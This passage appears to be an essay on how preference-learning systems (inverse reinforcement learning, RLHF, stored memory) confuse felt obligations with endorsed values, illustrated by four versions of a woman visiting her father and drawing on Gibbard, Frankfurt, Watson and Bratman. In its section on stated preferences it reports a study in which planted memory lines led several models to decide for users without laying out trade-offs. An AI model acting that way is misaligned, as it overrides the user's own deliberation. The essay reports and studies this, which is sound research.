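# Endorsed Values and Felt Obligations in Learning Human Preferences

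## The question, and how machines learn preferences

Preference learning uses machine learning to estimate what people want from the choices they make, the options they rate above others, and what they say about themselves. Route planners, recommender systems and chatbots all rely on it. A preference learner is any system that makes such inferences and then acts on them.

People often do things because they feel they have to. Felt obligation is the experience of being bound to do something, whether or not the person agrees on reflection that she is. She may endorse the obligation, which means standing behind it after considering it (philosophers disagree about what that takes), or she may reject it and still obey it for years. To an observer, acting on either kind of obligation looks much like doing what one wants. A system that learns by observing behavior can therefore mistake a pressure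 on someone for one of her values, or the reverse if its designers overcorrect.

### Four Lenas

Lena has lunch with her father every Sunday, and an AI assistant is learning to plan her week. Such an assistant is realistic. In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, which its *Introducing dots* describes as always-on agents. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements among the jobs the company says they can do.

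Even a faithful visitor misses a few weeks. Suppose Lena visited on 48 Sundays in a year and stayed home on four. Four different kinds of people could have that same record.

- Lena 1 enjoys the visits and feels no pressure to make them.
- Lena 2 rarely enjoys them. She feels bound to go, and when she thinks about it she concludes that she ought to. Hers is an endorsed duty.
- Lena 3 also feels bound. She has considered the duty and rejects it, and on Sunday morning she gets on the train anyway. Hers is an unendorsed duty.
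- Lena 4 feels bound and has never asked herself whether she should. Hers is an unexamined duty.

Whether Lena prefers lunch with her father to a free Sunday depends on what "prefer" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone ranks one thing above another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers read this ranking in at least three ways, as a disposition to choose one option, as liking it more, or as judging it better all things considered. Lena 1 has the disposition and the liking. Lena 2 has the disposition and the judgment, but very little of the liking. Lena 3 has the disposition without the judgment, and Lena 4 has the disposition but has made no judgment yet. A large part of the problem is that the word "preference" covers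 all four cases.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines values as what people care about, and norms as shared rules or expectations that guide behavior. "Visit your ageing parents" is a norm. It exists in Lena's family and town whether or not she agrees with it, and it can influence what she does even when nobody is checking.

### Learning from choices

Economists call the preferences they infer from a person's choices revealed preferences. Paul Samuelson proposed the most radical version of this idea in 1938, defining preferences by choice and leaving out mental states altogether. In the simplest version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, option X counts as at least as good as option Y if the person picks X from some set that also contains Y. Lena went to lunch when she could have stayed home, so lunch counts as at least as good as staying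 home. Most economists never fully accepted Samuelson's view, and many now treat preferences as states of mind. But economists still infer preferences from choices, and machine learning has adopted the method.

The machine-learning version of this question is inverse reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behavior. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for better actions. The problem is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for behavior that collects as much reward as possible.

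For Lena it would go roughly like this. A modeller lists the situations she can be in (father well, father ill, work piling up) and the actions open to her. The modeller then assumes that Lena acts to maximize her total expected reward over time, with some apparent randomness, because an observer never sees everything that bears on her decision. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under the standard assumption about this randomness, economists and machine-learning researchers arrive at the same formula:

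$$\log \frac{\pi(\text{lunch})}{\pi(\text{home})} = Q(\text{lunch}) - Q(\text{home})$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that Lena takes an action, and $Q$ is the action's value to her, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. If her situation is much the same each week, her odds of going are 48 to 4, or 12 to 1. The natural logarithm of 12 is about 2.5, so lunch is worth about 2.5 units more to her than staying home. The calculation gives the same answer for all four Lenas.

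In many applications, the reason behind a preference hardly matters. The largest published use that Rawat and Rust know of is a route-preference model with 360 million parameters. Researchers estimated it from 110 million Google Maps trips, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. A driver who avoids hills gets flatter routes whether she hates hills herself or has a carsick passenger.

A modeller could try to specify Lena's motive by hand, with one term in the reward function for her father's company and another for avoiding guilt. But every visit provides both, so the modeller can't tell from the calendar how to divide the 2.5 units between them (and many reward functions fit the same behavior in any case). Even if the modeller got the division right, a heavy weight on guilt would only show what moved Lena. Lena 2 and Lena 3 might have exactly the same weight and still disagree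 about whether the guilt is justified.

### Learning from comparisons

Companies that build chatbots also learn from people's comparisons of outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this method, usually shortened to RLHF, in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a single score for how good people would find it. Then they adjust the first model until its outputs score well.

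Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, spell out what such a system stores. Their raters watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, or both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. An average answer took three to five seconds. Each usable answer went into a database as a triple $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)$: two clips, and a $\mu$ that marks which of them the rater preferred. The researchers then fitted the scores $\hat r$ so that they predicted the answers, using

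$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^1)}{\exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^1) + \exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^2)}$$

where each sum adds up the predicted reward over the length of a clip. The bigger the gap in total score, the more confident the prediction.

In Lena's case, the options are weekly plans instead of clips. The assistant drafts one plan with the Sunday lunch and one with Sunday free. Lena 3 feels guilty about the free Sunday and taps the plan with the lunch. Lena 1 taps the same plan because she is looking forward to the lunch. Both choices add the same triple to the database. Christiano and colleagues also left out every pair that a rater marked as impossible to compare. That was reasonable for robot clips, but it would lose useful information about Lena, since a person torn between a duty and a wish may well give that answer.

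Later systems often collect more than this and then discard most of it. Lambert describes an early Anthropic interface that gave raters an eight-point scale and room for notes on the conversation, but the developers still reduced the ratings to a binary signal for training. Some researchers have proposed learning from written feedback, though the field has pursued this in less detail. One exception is *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), which simulates how individual evaluators judge. Along with each label, it stores the evaluator's explanation of the criteria and trade-offs behind the decision and a trace of what they looked at and for how long. This is much closer to what Lena's assistant would need, but it records the reasons for a choice without recording whether the evaluator endorses those reasons. Lena 2 and Lena 3 could both say "I'd feel terrible if I didn't go."

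### Learning from what people say

A stated preference is one that a person reports in words. People can describe motives that their calendars don't show, so asking them seems like the obvious solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such an answer can be treated either as one more piece of behavior, like any other choice, or as an introspective report from someone with privileged access to her own mind. Lena's answer might reveal why she goes only if we treat it as an introspective report.

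In practice she will probably type something like "keep Sundays free, I have lunch with Dad." All four Lenas could type that, and the assistant would save it as a line in its memory. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests how saved preferences affect twenty decisions that depend on what the user cares about most, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With neutral material in memory, the models decided for the user, naming an option without laying out the trade-off, in 0 to 3 percent of answers. With a planted preference, DeepSeek did so in 95 percent of answers, Gemini in 80 percent and GLM in 38 percent, while Haiku ignored the planted line. Even a stored preference for short answers, which has no bearing on insurance, had the same effect in 38 percent of Gemini's answers and 33 percent of DeepSeek's. Insurance is very different from family duty, and the models varied a lot. But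 an assistant that behaved this way with Lena 3 could use her single line about Sundays to settle questions she would have liked to reopen.

Edelman and colleagues trace the gap to how systems represent preferences. An ordering of options captures "the what of a choice, not the why," so a person who puts career ahead of relationships looks the same whether ambition or social pressure drives her. They also criticize systems that store values as plain text. A sentence can include a reason, but a system with no account of what a value is has no way to label the sentence as a value, a habit, or a rule the speaker resents. So even when Lena explains herself, the record doesn't show whether she endorses the explanation.

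### Mistakes in both directions

As long as every Sunday resembles the last, the assistant can plan Lena's week without knowing why she goes. Her motive matters when something changes, such as her father moving two hours away or a friend proposing a standing Sunday hike. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a model of someone's preferences that leaves out her reasons is unlikely to extend those preferences to new options in ways she would endorse. The four Lenas illustrate this, since they may want quite different things from the assistant even after a year of identical Sundays.

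For Lena 3, the software books the longer train journey and declines the hike, because lunch is 2.5 units ahead. She has already concluded that she may stay home, but she would now have to cancel a ticket and explain herself, so she goes. The software then counts the visit as new evidence that she wants to go, further entrenching a pressure she would like to be free of.

A designer who noticed this might have the assistant discount anything that looks like duty, perhaps by checking how cheerful Lena's messages are after each visit. This would help Lena 3 but harm Lena 2, whose messages are no more cheerful but who visits because she thinks she should. Planning her week around her moods would remove a commitment she lives by, and her father would eat alone. He has never rated a plan or entered a preference himself, so the assistant accounts for his interests only through her sense of duty.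 If it discounts that duty, it discounts his interests too.

These mistakes fall on different people. When the assistant entrenches a duty that Lena 3 rejects, she bears most of the cost, and she can at least complain. When it discards a duty that Lena 2 endorses, part of the cost lands on someone who isn't the user and may never learn why the visits stopped. That is a reason for some caution about discarding duties, though hardly a license to entrench them, since a lifetime of resented Sundays is no small harm. Lena 4 is awkward in another way. She has no verdict for the assistant to get right or wrong, and any plan that treats the matter as settled, with the lunch or without it, gets ahead of her. (Which policy an assistant should follow under this much uncertainty is a separate problem.)

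### What Lena feels, what she endorses, what she owes

Three questions are easy to run together here. What does Lena feel? What does she endorse? And what does she really owe her father?

Lenas 2, 3 and 4 all feel bound by the duty, which is a fact about their psychology. They differ in what they endorse, which is the position each takes after considering that feeling. Lena 2 accepts the duty, Lena 3 rejects it, and Lena 4 hasn't yet reached a position.

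What she owes him depends on much more than her state of mind, including what she has promised, how much he needs her, whether her brother comes by on Wednesdays, and perhaps what he did for her. Her considered view counts for something, but it can be wrong. Lena 3 may have thought carefully and still overlooked a promise she made to her mother. Lena 2 may be visiting out of duty when he would be happier with a phone call and his Sundays to himself. Lena 1 feels no obligation but may have one, and she would have little occasion to notice it because she is always there.

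Better preference learning would not close this last gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a preference, which is always some agent's evaluation, from the claim that one thing is better than another in an objective or impersonal sense. Lambert raises the related worry that revealed preference may run into Hume's guillotine, the principle that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is." An assistant with perfect knowledge of Lena 3's feelings and her verdict would respect that verdict by clearing her Sundays. Whether it had also helped her to wrong her father would depend on facts about him that are not in her calendar.

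## Felt obligation: being moved by a norm without accepting it

Lena 3 has concluded that she may stay home on Sundays, but she still takes the train. *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, describes people in her position and distinguishes accepting a norm from merely being in its grip.

For Gibbard, a norm is an imperative such as "visit your father every week," whether or not anyone has ever stated it. *Norm-expressivism and regress* (Tanyi, 2017) explains his distinction between internalizing a norm and accepting one. Someone internalizes a norm when she acquires a particular kind of motivational tendency to behave as it prescribes, which animals can do too. Accepting a norm requires language. People discuss what to do in situations they aren't currently in ("what if Dad couldn't live alone?"), and their conclusions influence what they do when the situation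 arises, an influence Gibbard calls normative governance. Someone accepts a norm when she is in whatever state of mind makes a person avow it sincerely in such discussions, under pressure to be consistent, and then act under its influence. She is in the grip of a norm when she has internalized it but thinks that following it makes no sense.

A person can feel obligated by a norm whether or not she accepts it. Lena 2 has internalized the norm about visiting and also accepts it, while Lena 3 is in its grip without accepting it. Lena 4 is harder to place because, on Tanyi's reading, people who merely internalize a norm reject it as unjustified, and she has never rejected this one. If a cousin raised the subject at dinner, she might well say that of course you visit your father, and by Gibbard's definition her readiness to say so is some evidence that she accepts the norm. But she hasn't endorsed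 the norm, because she hasn't thought about it.

Sinnott-Armstrong (1993) criticizes Gibbard's account of acceptance in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*. He points out that philosophy students will avow extreme libertarianism just to see whether they can defend it, without believing it. He also describes a case that is roughly the reverse of Lena 3. Someone concludes that he is morally required to report his betting income, but he is sure that nobody will catch him and that he won't feel guilty, and he has no motivation to report it. If acceptance requires motivation, this man doesn't accept a norm he sincerely believes in. If it doesn't, Sinnott-Armstrong argues, Gibbard has given up what made the theory distinctive. The objection doesn't affect the other half of the distinction, because a person can be moved by a norm she rejects, whatever acceptance requires.

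### Milgram's experiments

Gibbard's best-known illustration comes from the obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the early 1960s. Milgram recruited people through the New Haven newspapers for what he described as a study of learning and memory. He paid them four dollars plus fifty cents for carfare, which Pigden and Gillet remark in *Milgram, Method and Morality* that most could have given back without misgivings. Each recruit played a teacher who read out word pairs to another man, secretly an actor, and gave him what the recruit believed was an electric shock for every wrong answer. The shocks rose by 15 volts each time, up to a maximum of 450. When a recruit balked, the experimenter had four scripted prods, from "please continue" to "You have no other choice. You must go on." In the most commonly cited version, 26 of 40 recruits continued to 450 volts.

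Gibbard sees a conflict of norms here. One norm forbids hurting people, and others require following directions and cooperating. The subjects accepted the first and, at least in that room, rejected the others. They thought they had no good reason to go on. But they had internalized the norms of cooperation, which moved them overwhelmingly, and the motivation seemed alien to them as they acted on it. Their situation was the same as Lena 3's, except that the stakes were much higher and the instructions came from an experimenter they didn't know.

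Newer work complicates this reading. Künstler (2024), in *Understanding the Actions of Milgram's Subjects in Terms of Anscombe's Conception*, reviews findings from Milgram's archives and from a partial replication by the psychologist Jerry Burger. Burger found that everyone who heard the one prod phrased as a flat order quit anyway. This is a problem for Milgram's view that subordinates hand over responsibility to whoever gives the orders, but less of one for Gibbard's, because a norm of cooperation can move people when nobody is giving orders. Künstler proposes that the subjects took on an obligation when they agreed to the rules of the study, and heard the prods as the experimenter's refusal to release them from it.

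Other findings are a bigger problem for Gibbard's reading. Some researchers think the subjects who continued believed at the time that they were acting legitimately. Gina Perry and colleagues argue that many didn't believe the shocks were real. Neither group would have been acting against its own judgment. Gibbard's reading applies only to people who thought they should stop but kept going, and we can't tell how many of the 26 men who reached 450 volts were like that. It does fit the subjects who protested and carried on, so the experiments are a good illustration of being in the grip of a norm, though a poor measure of how common it is.

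### Degrees of grip

A person can be in the grip of a norm without feeling anything. In an abstract for Utrecht University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes that being in the grip of a norm comes in grades, from bare motivational tendencies to more sophisticated ways of guiding action. Many of these operate unconsciously. In *Toolmaking and the evolution of normative cognition*, Birch (2021) gives the example of choosing a seat in a lecture hall. He knows without being told that he shouldn't sit directly in front of someone when plenty of empty seats have a clear view, yet he could never write out all the norms he is following.

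Birch lists three ingredients of guidance by norms: the person notices or anticipates a breach, feels some pressure to prevent or correct it (such as discomfort, shame or anger), and knows what would put things right. On Friday evening Lena 3 notices that she hasn't bought a ticket, feels uneasy, and knows that either buying one or phoning her father with an excuse would help. Felt obligation requires the pressure to be strong enough that the person is aware of it. The pressure from the lecture-hall norms is usually too weak for that, so a person can be in the grip of many norms without feeling obligated by them.

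Birch (2021) thinks the pressure to follow a norm may persist after someone decides to do otherwise, at least in skilled activities, which he believes are guided by norms too. In *Refining the Skill Hypothesis*, he considers an expert cyclist who rides clumsily on purpose to avoid embarrassing a slower friend. He predicts that clumsy riding will still feel wrong to her, because the standard of good riding is part of the mental model that controls her riding, whatever her goal is that day. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests instead that the standard may belong to her goal, so a new goal would bring a new standard. Nobody has tested this yet, and cycling is very different from a family lunch, but the two views suggest different explanations for Lena 3's unease on Sundays. If Birch is right, it could be left over from training that her decision didn't change. If Railton is right, she may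 still have the goal of being a dutiful daughter, even though she says she has dropped it.

### How a norm gets inside a person

In 2006 the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed a model of how people acquire norms. *Supplement to The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Kelly, Westra and Setman, 2025) reproduces it as a diagram. The model starts with cues in a child's surroundings, such as what adults do and what they scold others for. An acquisition mechanism infers a rule from these cues. This mechanism begins working early in life, and the child has no choice about it. The rule then goes into a store of norms (labeled "norm data base" in the diagram). Stored rules motivate people both to comply and to punish those who don't.

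Children can do the first part with very little evidence. In one experiment by the psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues, three-year-olds who saw an adult do something once concluded that it ought to be done that way, and corrected others who did it differently. Lena may have had much more evidence. Perhaps her parents drove to her grandmother's every weekend and often talked in the car about the uncle who never came. She could have learned the norm this way without anyone asking whether she agreed with it.

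Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, distinguishes internalized norms from other rules that people know or follow. A driver who loves speed but keeps to 55 miles per hour to avoid a ticket is following an incentivized norm, and she will speed up where she knows there are no police. A basketball fan may know all the rules without ever playing, so they don't move him at all. Kelly uses the term "avowed norms" for rules that people adopt deliberately, such as writing in a journal for half an hour a day. An internalized norm, by contrast, moves a person directly, without the promise of a reward and largely without passing through her practical reasoning. Guilt, shame and lost self-esteem help enforce it from inside. She often has to inhibit the urge to comply in order to act against the norm.

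This would explain a good deal about Lena 3. Kelly suspects that avowed and internalized norms depend on quite different psychological mechanisms. If so, her decision that she may stay home could be sincere and still leave the older rule in place. The model also predicts that she may be annoyed with her brother for skipping his Wednesday visit, even though she doesn't think he has a duty to go, because an internalized norm motivates punishment as well as compliance. Her calendar can't show this annoyance. Mere preferences rarely produce it, since people who just enjoy hiking rarely resent those who stay indoors.

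Researchers disagree about how much of this machinery is innate. Sripada and Stich considered it innate, and many later researchers agree that people inherit mental processes dedicated to norms. Heyes (2023) challenges that view and gives a larger role to general-purpose learning and culture. Heyes has since agreed with critics that this account included too little about the feeling of pressure to conform, which is the part that matters most here. The disagreement is about where the capacity comes from, so even a norm that Lena learned entirely through general-purpose learning could still bother her on an empty Sunday.

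### Where the pressure comes from

Kelly also asks whether the motivation to follow norms is psychologically basic, and gives four possible answers. Each rule might get its motivation from an emotion such as shame, anger or disgust. The motivation might come from a wider range of sources, including desires and the tendency to imitate. Emotions and norms might both be built from something simpler, raw good or bad feeling. Or the system that handles norms might have its own motivation. Kelly doesn't choose among these answers, and notes that showing the last would probably require ruling out the others. The answer could matter in practice for Lena 3. Overcoming her shame should weaken her sense of duty if that duty comes from shame, but if norms have their own motivation, she could lose all her shame and still feel that she has to go.

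In Tomasello's 2020 account, obligation comes from cooperation. Two people who commit themselves to a joint activity form a "we," and each accepts that the "we" may hold them to their part. The sense of obligation is the pressure that this "we" puts on "me." That is why, when one partner breaks the commitment, the other protests and the offender apologizes or makes excuses. Tomasello argues that young children first feel this obligation within shared activities and only later extend it to the group. The account captures Lena's feeling that she would be letting down a particular man, which a list of stored rules leaves out.

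Some commentators objected that people recognize obligations where there is little or no cooperation. Parents owe care to a newborn, who can't be anyone's partner in a joint project. Lena's case is similar, since her tie to her father began before she could agree to anything. Tomasello argues in *Norms Require Not Just Technical Skill* that norms need real cooperation, and that partners must share an understanding of how each role ought to go. Birch disputes the second claim, arguing that a saxophonist can play well in a jazz band without knowing what makes for excellent drumming, as long as the players can predict and respond to one another. Together, these objections make it doubtful that every felt obligation grew out of a shared project, though neither shows that cooperation is unimportant to obligation.

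In 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed more specifically that the brain has an innate "approval reward," which makes it pleasant when friends and admired people feel good about us and unpleasant when they feel bad about us. Imagining their reaction triggers a weaker version, and Byrnes guesses that people may do this thousands of times a day. This would explain why someone follows a norm when nobody will find out. The hypothesis also predicts that people absorb norms selectively, with thirteen-year-olds copying seventeen-year-olds and ignoring forty-year-olds.

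This is still a hypothesis, and Byrnes traces the reward to small groups of neurons that, as far as Byrnes knows, nobody has identified. One reader objected that a desire for approval explains why people obey norms, but not how they started punishing violators. Byrnes answered that people first get angry at anyone who makes their lives worse, and observers learn to treat anger as a sign of what someone values. Getting angry at a violator then becomes a way to win approval from people who value the norm. This answer is plausible, but it adds a step that also needs evidence. If Byrnes is right, the strength of Lena 3's obligation should depend partly on whose opinion she cares about, and it might fade if she came to admire people who rarely see their parents.

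Morris and Cushman (2018) express rival explanations of why people follow norms in a single reinforcement-learning framework, to identify exactly which variables a norm might change. A norm might make the visit itself rewarding, for example, or attach a penalty to staying home.

### What felt obligation is not

Lena could keep visiting for other reasons that are easy to confuse with obligation. One way to tell them apart is to imagine changing the situation and ask whether she would still feel pressure to visit.

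Suppose that her father's memory has failed and he will never know whether she came. If she had been going only to avoid his reproaches, she could now stop, like Kelly's driver on an empty highway. If she feels obligated, his forgetting won't release her, and it may even make staying away feel worse. (The test isn't perfect, because people can go on fearing a punishment that they know won't come.)

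Habit is easier to rule out. If her Sunday trip were only a habit and a rail strike stopped it, she might not know what to do with the day, but she wouldn't feel that she had wronged anyone or owed her father a call. Sinnott-Armstrong makes a similar point about smoking, which a person can do out of habit without accepting any norm that requires or even permits it.

Lena's sympathy is concern for how her father is doing. If a neighbor cooked him lunch and he had a wonderful afternoon, that would satisfy her sympathy. It might not satisfy her sense of obligation, because she was the one who was supposed to be there. In practice, the two feelings often occur together.

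A person can judge that they have a duty without any feeling, as the man with the betting income does. The judgment also involves a claim that a feeling doesn't. *Gripped by Authority* attributes two kinds of force to moral judgments. Such judgments motivate people independently of what those people already want, and people who make them take them to outrank those wants as reasons. Lena 3 feels something like the first kind of force but denies the second, because she thinks her wish for a free Sunday is a perfectly good reason to stay home.

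Felt obligation also differs from the "introjected" motives that psychologists measure, which are motives to avoid guilt or protect self-esteem. The two overlap heavily, but Lena 2 can feel obligated to visit and still go mainly because she thinks the visits are important.

### Scrupulosity

Moral scrupulosity, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder, is a hard test for the definition. People with scrupulosity may repeatedly confess trivial lies, or drive back to check that they haven't run somebody over. In *Clean Hands* (2019), the philosophers Jesse Summers and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong describe its moral perfectionism, chronic doubt, and tendency to treat a bad thought as nearly as wrong as a bad act. They argue that scrupulosity is a mental illness rather than extreme virtue, and that anxiety drives the moral judgments that come with it.

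Some patients know their duties are excessive. A man who turns his car around for the third time, while telling his passenger he knows he hit nothing, has a felt obligation he rejects. He clearly fits the definition, and his case shows how strong an unendorsed duty can be. Other patients think their standards are right and everybody else is careless. They also feel obligated, but they avow, defend and act on the norm, so they seem to accept it in Gibbard's sense. If Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong are right that anxiety drives the judgment, sincere avowal is weak evidence that the patient has considered the norm on its merits.

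The definition of felt obligation should exclude compulsions that don't involve a sense of violating a norm. Unlike someone with scrupulosity, a person with another form of obsessive-compulsive disorder may feel that she has to straighten every picture frame in a room, without thinking that crooked frames wrong anyone or break any rule. In practice, the distinction can be hard to draw. A person who washes his hands for an hour may do it because they feel dirty, or because he believes he owes it to his children not to make them ill. In the second case he feels obligated, however excessive the washing is.

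### Guilt that outlasts the belief

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines a man raised in a strict religious sect that taught him it was wrong to go to the theater. He no longer believes this but says he still feels guilty whenever he goes. Rawls says the man has an uneasy feeling that resembles guilt but isn't guilt in the proper sense. The man lacks the beliefs that normally come with guilt, and he isn't about to apologize to anyone or resolve never to see another play.

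Rawls may be right about the word "guilt," but to identify felt obligation, what the man feels matters more than what we call it. If he sits through the second act feeling that he ought to leave, he feels bound by the old rule, and so he may go to fewer plays. A system that recommends evenings out would mistake this for a lack of interest in the theater.

Lena 3 is a less clear case than Rawls's theatergoer. When she misses a Sunday, she does apologize, and usually promises to come the week after. By Rawls's standard that looks like real guilt, which would mean that some part of her still believes she did something wrong. On Sripada and Stich's model, a rule she absorbed in childhood could keep producing guilt and apologies for years after she stopped believing in it, and we could then learn little from her guilt about whether she was right to reject the duty. Or the guilt could be a sign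 that she hasn't finished thinking. She may be responding to something her arguments for staying home left out, such as how her father sounded the last time she canceled.

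## Endorsement: what makes a motive a person's own

Lena 3's guilt occurs in her own mind and gets her onto the train, so in one sense it is obviously hers. When she says "that isn't me, that's how my parents raised me," she means that she doesn't stand behind it. Philosophers have argued for half a century about what it means to stand behind a motive. They usually write about free will or personal autonomy, but their answers also apply to the Lenas. They disagree about which Lenas' motives are their own, and they disagree most about Lena 4.

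### Frankfurt: desires about desires

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as have lunch with Dad. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or be rid of, a first-order desire. Frankfurt is most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. A man who is curious about what it's like to crave heroin may want to feel the craving without wanting it to make him take the drug. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition in favor of taking heroin.

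Frankfurt illustrates the theory with drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to be the one that moves him. When he takes the drug anyway, he can truthfully describe what moves him as "a force other than his own." A second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him. A third is glad to be addicted. His will isn't free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it, but he still takes the drug "of his own free will." Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, finds Frankfurt unclear about this third addict, but the craving is clearly his own, because he wants it to move him.

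Lena 2 has the same structure as the willing addict. She would feel the pull on Sunday morning whether or not she approved of it, and she does approve. Lena 3 is like the unwilling addict, with guilt in place of the craving for heroin. Lena 4 is not a wanton in general, since she wishes she wanted to exercise and has views about many of her other motives. But she has no second-order volition about this motive, so the 1971 theory gives no reason to call it either hers or alien.

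Frankfurt's later work suggests a different answer for Lena 4. *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (Frankfurt, 2005) describes identifying with the contents of one's own mind as "simply the default condition," which comes about so easily that people rarely notice it. Lena 4 has never rejected her sense of duty, so she has probably identified with it already. If acceptance can be that effortless, there is almost no difference between an unexamined duty and an endorsed one.

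The lecture also allows for acceptance "in weary resignation." That suits Lena 2, who doesn't have to like her motive to endorse it. It is more awkward for Lena 3 ten years from now, when she still thinks the duty baseless but has given up fighting it. Frankfurt says people are no longer responsible for a motive if they renounce it and struggle conscientiously to keep it from affecting what they do. Lena 3 has renounced hers, but she has usually bought the ticket by Friday, so it is unclear how hard she struggles against it.

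Frankfurt thinks that when someone disowns a desire, it no longer counts at all in her deliberation. He imagines having a sudden urge to kill a son he loves. The urge gives him no reason to kill him, not even a weak one that better reasons outweigh. A desire by itself, he writes, gives a person "a problem," which is whether to accept it or shut it out. If that's right, an assistant planning Lena 3's week should give her guilt no weight as a reason for going, rather than a small weight.

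### Watson: what a person judges worthwhile

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) rejects Frankfurt's account of what makes a motive a person's own. He distinguishes desiring something from valuing it, or thinking it good or worth doing. He takes from Plato the idea that judging something good can itself move a person to act, so that reason does more than work out how to satisfy desires she already has. A person's valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with her beliefs about the facts, lead her to judge what to do all things considered. Her motivational system consists of whatever actually moves her. The two largely overlap, but when they differ, people can intentionally do things they don't value.

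Several of Watson's examples involve sudden urges, such as a mother's impulse to drown her bawling child in the bath and a losing squash player's desire to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. But Watson warns that appetites and passions are not the only motives that can be independent of a person's judgment. Someone may be reluctant to move away from the family and feel compunction at the thought, yet this reluctance may rest "solely upon acculturation" and not on any current judgment about what to do. Someone else has learned to think that divorce is always to be avoided, and remains averse to it despite seeing no justification for staying married. Watson uses Freud's terms to say that people can be as dissociated from the super-ego as from the id.

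This is very close to Lena 3's case. The word "solely" matters because Lena 2 also learned from her parents that daughters visit, but her present judgment supports the visits and Lena 3's doesn't. Watson also notes that such attitudes are easy to mistake for values because people express them in evaluative language ("divorce is wicked") and feel guilty when they act against them. By Watson's standard, neither moral language nor guilt is enough to show that Lena 3 values going.

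He calls these attitudes nonrational in the same sense as hunger, since both can persist whatever the person concludes. Lena 3's judgment supports the lie-in, so his account conflicts with the common view that duty belongs to a person's better self and the wish for a lie-in to her lower one.

On Watson's account, Lena 3's guilt still has a small role, one missing from Frankfurt's treatment of the murderous urge. Frustrated desires hurt, and the pain gives a person a reason to get rid of the desire, by satisfying it or by other means (Watson suggests tranquilizers or cold showers). So Lena 3 has some reason to spare herself a miserable Sunday. Lunch would do that, and so would getting over the guilt. The assistant could take the relief into account without treating the lunch as something she values.

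The account is harder to apply to Lena 4. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she articulates, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Lena hasn't had such a moment about her father. Watson admits it is something of a fiction that most people have articulate conceptions of the good life, so perhaps what she *would* articulate should count. In that case, whether she values the visits depends on what she would say about them in such a moment, and she has never said it.

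The "cool moment" also causes some trouble for Lena 3, because judging calmly can prevent some distortions but can also make a person overlook relevant facts. Watson points out that a desire can color someone's judgment while it lasts. After a phone call with her father on Saturday night, she may sincerely say that a daughter ought to visit, and by Tuesday she may think she said it only out of guilt. Watson would presumably accept Tuesday's judgment. But the call might have reminded her of something true, such as how lonely he is, which is easy to forget on a busy Tuesday.

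In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), Watson later conceded that a person can fully embrace a course of action that she doesn't judge best. Suppose Lena thinks her Sundays would be better spent finishing her degree, but she goes to lunch anyway and doesn't want to do otherwise. The visits don't seem at all alien to her.

### Bratman: policies about what counts as a reason

Michael Bratman starts from planning. People decide on Monday what to do on Sunday, and they adopt standing policies, such as not answering work email after nine. In *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason* (1996), he proposes that to identify with a desire is to decide to treat it as a reason in reasoning, planning and action, and to actually treat it as one. His later work explains identification largely through policies of this kind, which can exclude a desire as well as admit it. Someone who often wants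 revenge can have a policy of giving that desire no weight, and she may go on wanting revenge for years without ever treating the desire as a reason.

*Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) emphasizes that people see themselves as persisting over time, with projects that they begin, develop and complete. A passing wish does little to connect the parts of such a life. Lena's policy about Sundays connects what she decides in March with what she does in October, and Bratman thinks this connection helps explain why a policy, rather than a desire, can represent where she stands.

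Lena 2 has such a policy. When a friend suggests a Sunday hike, she asks herself whether she could see her father on Saturday instead, so the duty is a premise in her planning. Lena 3's case depends on why she turns the hike down. If she declines on Thursday because "Dad's expecting me," she is treating the duty as a reason, whatever she decided about it. But she may decline because she knows she'll give in to guilt on Sunday morning and doesn't want to leave her friend waiting at the trailhead. Then she is planning around her guilt as she would plan around rain. Lena 4 treats the duty as a reason every week but never decided to, so she meets only half of Bratman's 1996 proposal.

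Plans are somewhat easier to observe than second-order desires, so this account could appeal to a designer, though the two Thursday refusals would still look identical in a calendar.

### The regress objection

Watson's main objection to Frankfurt is that someone can be a wanton about her second-order desires. The argument, applied to Lena 3, goes step by step as follows.

1. Lena 3 wants to go and also wants to stay home. According to Frankfurt, staying home is what she really wants, because she has a second-order volition in its favor.
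2. That volition is itself a desire.
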